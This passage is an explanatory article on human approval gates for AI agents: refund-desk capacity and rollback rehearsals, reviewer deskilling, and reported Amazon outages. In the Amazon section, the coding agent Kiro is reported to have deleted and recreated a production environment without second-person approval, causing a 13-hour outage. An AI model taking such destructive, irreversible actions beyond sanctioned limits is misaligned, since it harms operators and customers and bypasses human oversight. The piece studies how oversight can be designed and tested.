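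A sensible compromise is to run the new model on stored claims with known answers, investigate any disagreement, and then spend one week at the original cap of 200 with staff checking every automatic refund. Khan and Kumar K S propose a similar replay for coding agents, with automatic demotion if a model upgrade makes the results worse. This compromise would cost the refund desk about $2,000 and would pay for itself if more than about 2% of new models had a fault that would otherwise use up a week's cap on bad refunds. The full retest is easier to justify for an agent that changes production databases, where one error can be far more expensive.

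### Reviewers, queues and rehearsals

If all 2,000 weekly refunds return to the desk and the manager has kept enough staff for only 1,000, the backlog grows by 1,000 claims a week. After three weeks, a new claim waits about three weeks for a decision. Staff under that pressure may start accepting proposals without reading them, and their approval would then no longer be a real check. A partial reversal is often more realistic. Going back to the cap of 600 would leave staff with 1,400 refunds a week, or 47 hours of work, and the retailer could choose the simplest claims to refund automatically.

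The reviewers may also be out of practice. A refund reviewer who moved to the telephone team in January, for example, may not recognize a type of fraud that appeared in March. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that work with AI, cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that operators of a more reliable system get less practice and so are less able to step in when it fails. Bara expects experienced staff to catch fewer AI errors after months of reduced practice, without anyone noticing the decline. The supporting research comes mainly from aviation and healthcare, and nobody has tested the framework in the field.

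AWS advises testing rollback procedures every quarter. It lists leaving a procedure untested as a common mistake because teams then discover during an incident that it doesn't work. Software can restore an earlier configuration automatically, but it can't supply trained reviewers, so the retailer's rehearsal has to include the reviewers.

Once a quarter, the desk could turn the gate on for a full day without warning the reviewers. They would handle 400 refunds in about 13 combined hours, at a cost of roughly $330. Someone outside the desk would add seeded errors and compare the share caught with the 25% recorded before launch. The desk would also learn whether former reviewers still had access to the approval screen, and the reviewers would regain some of the practice they had lost.

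### Amazon's outages and its review rules

Amazon added human review after a December 2025 outage involving an AI agent, and reportedly tightened its rules again in March 2026. Amazon disputes much of the reporting, including whether the March change happened.

The December outage interrupted AWS Cost Explorer for 13 hours. According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers had let the coding agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not. Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

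Amazon, which blamed a misconfigured role, replied in February that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had inquired about it. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but confirmed that it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Amazon therefore restored a human check while maintaining that AI was not to blame. This is reasonable, because a second reader might catch a destructive change whether a person or an AI proposed it.

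Amazon's retail site went down for nearly six hours in March, leaving customers unable to complete purchases, and Amazon blamed an erroneous software deployment. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note that described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In the note, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need sign-off from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes.

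Roytburg (2026) adds in the Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference to generative AI from the document before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It described the meeting as a routine weekly review and said that only one recent incident involved AI tools and none was caused by AI-written code. The accounts may be partly compatible if the extra checks applied to all changes in critical systems, or if Amazon dropped the sign-off rule before it took effect, but the published evidence doesn't settle this. A dated register entry recording the old rule, the new rule and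 the reason for the change would have settled it.

In the one incident that Amazon connects with AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A person was already making the decision, so restoring an approval gate would have helped only if the approver had checked the source. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance and addressed the issue.

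More review also requires experienced reviewers. Amazon cut 16,000 corporate jobs in January, and engineers told the Financial Times that earlier cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Amazon disputes that link and has not moved away from AI tools since. In October, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) shared a memo urging the company's engineers to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible and to judge their work by its long-term results.
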